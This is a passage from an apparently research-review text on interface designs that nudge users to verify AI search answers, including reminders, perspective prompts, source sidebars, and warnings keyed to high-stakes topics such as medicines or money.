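People who feel they know a topic and people who know nothing about it may need different help. In the study by Singh and colleagues, one student who had no prompts said the AI's answers matched what they already knew, so it hadn't occurred to them that the answers might be wrong. A reminder to check might have helped. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the less knowledgeable participants often settled for a single agreeing page. They may have needed help comparing sources more than a reminder to open one.

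No experiment has shown that adapting the help in this way works. In the copilot study, familiarity did not predict whether people answered correctly or how many results they opened. But average familiarity with the three questions ranged only from 1.8 to 3.1 out of 7, and the researchers adjusted for familiarity without testing whether the copilot helped some people more than others. Adapting the help would also require measuring what each user knows, and people's own ratings are unreliable.

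Adapting to the topic would be easier, since a system can often detect from the question that a subject is disputed. Highlighting seems poorly suited to such questions because every statement in a one-sided answer can be true and highly probable. A prompt about missing perspectives addresses the problem more directly. Students in Singh and colleagues' study rated that prompt the most helpful, and one realised only after seeing it that Perplexity had given them nothing but positive points. In *MetaCues*, though, query divergence increased less on the more controversial topic, and that increase may not have been real.

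How a page displays its sources may matter too. In a 2026 experiment, He and Liu compared several layouts, including a sidebar that lined up each source with the sentence citing it. As the number of citations rose, sidebar users scored higher than other participants on an automated assessment of critical thinking. All the questions were about public policy, so the experiment can't show whether disputed topics need a different layout from undisputed ones.

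Another option is to broaden the answer itself. In Leung and Urminsky's studies, broader answers changed beliefs without requiring people to check anything, though mostly on mild topics.

The possible harm from a wrong answer may be a better guide to when a tool should prompt checking than familiarity or controversy. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a quarter of participants said they decided whether to verify an answer by considering what could happen if it was wrong. A tool could do the same by saving its warnings for questions about medicines or money, where a few extra minutes of checking would be easier to justify. Researchers would still need to test it with both right and wrong answers to see whether it helped people tell them apart or only made them more doubtful.
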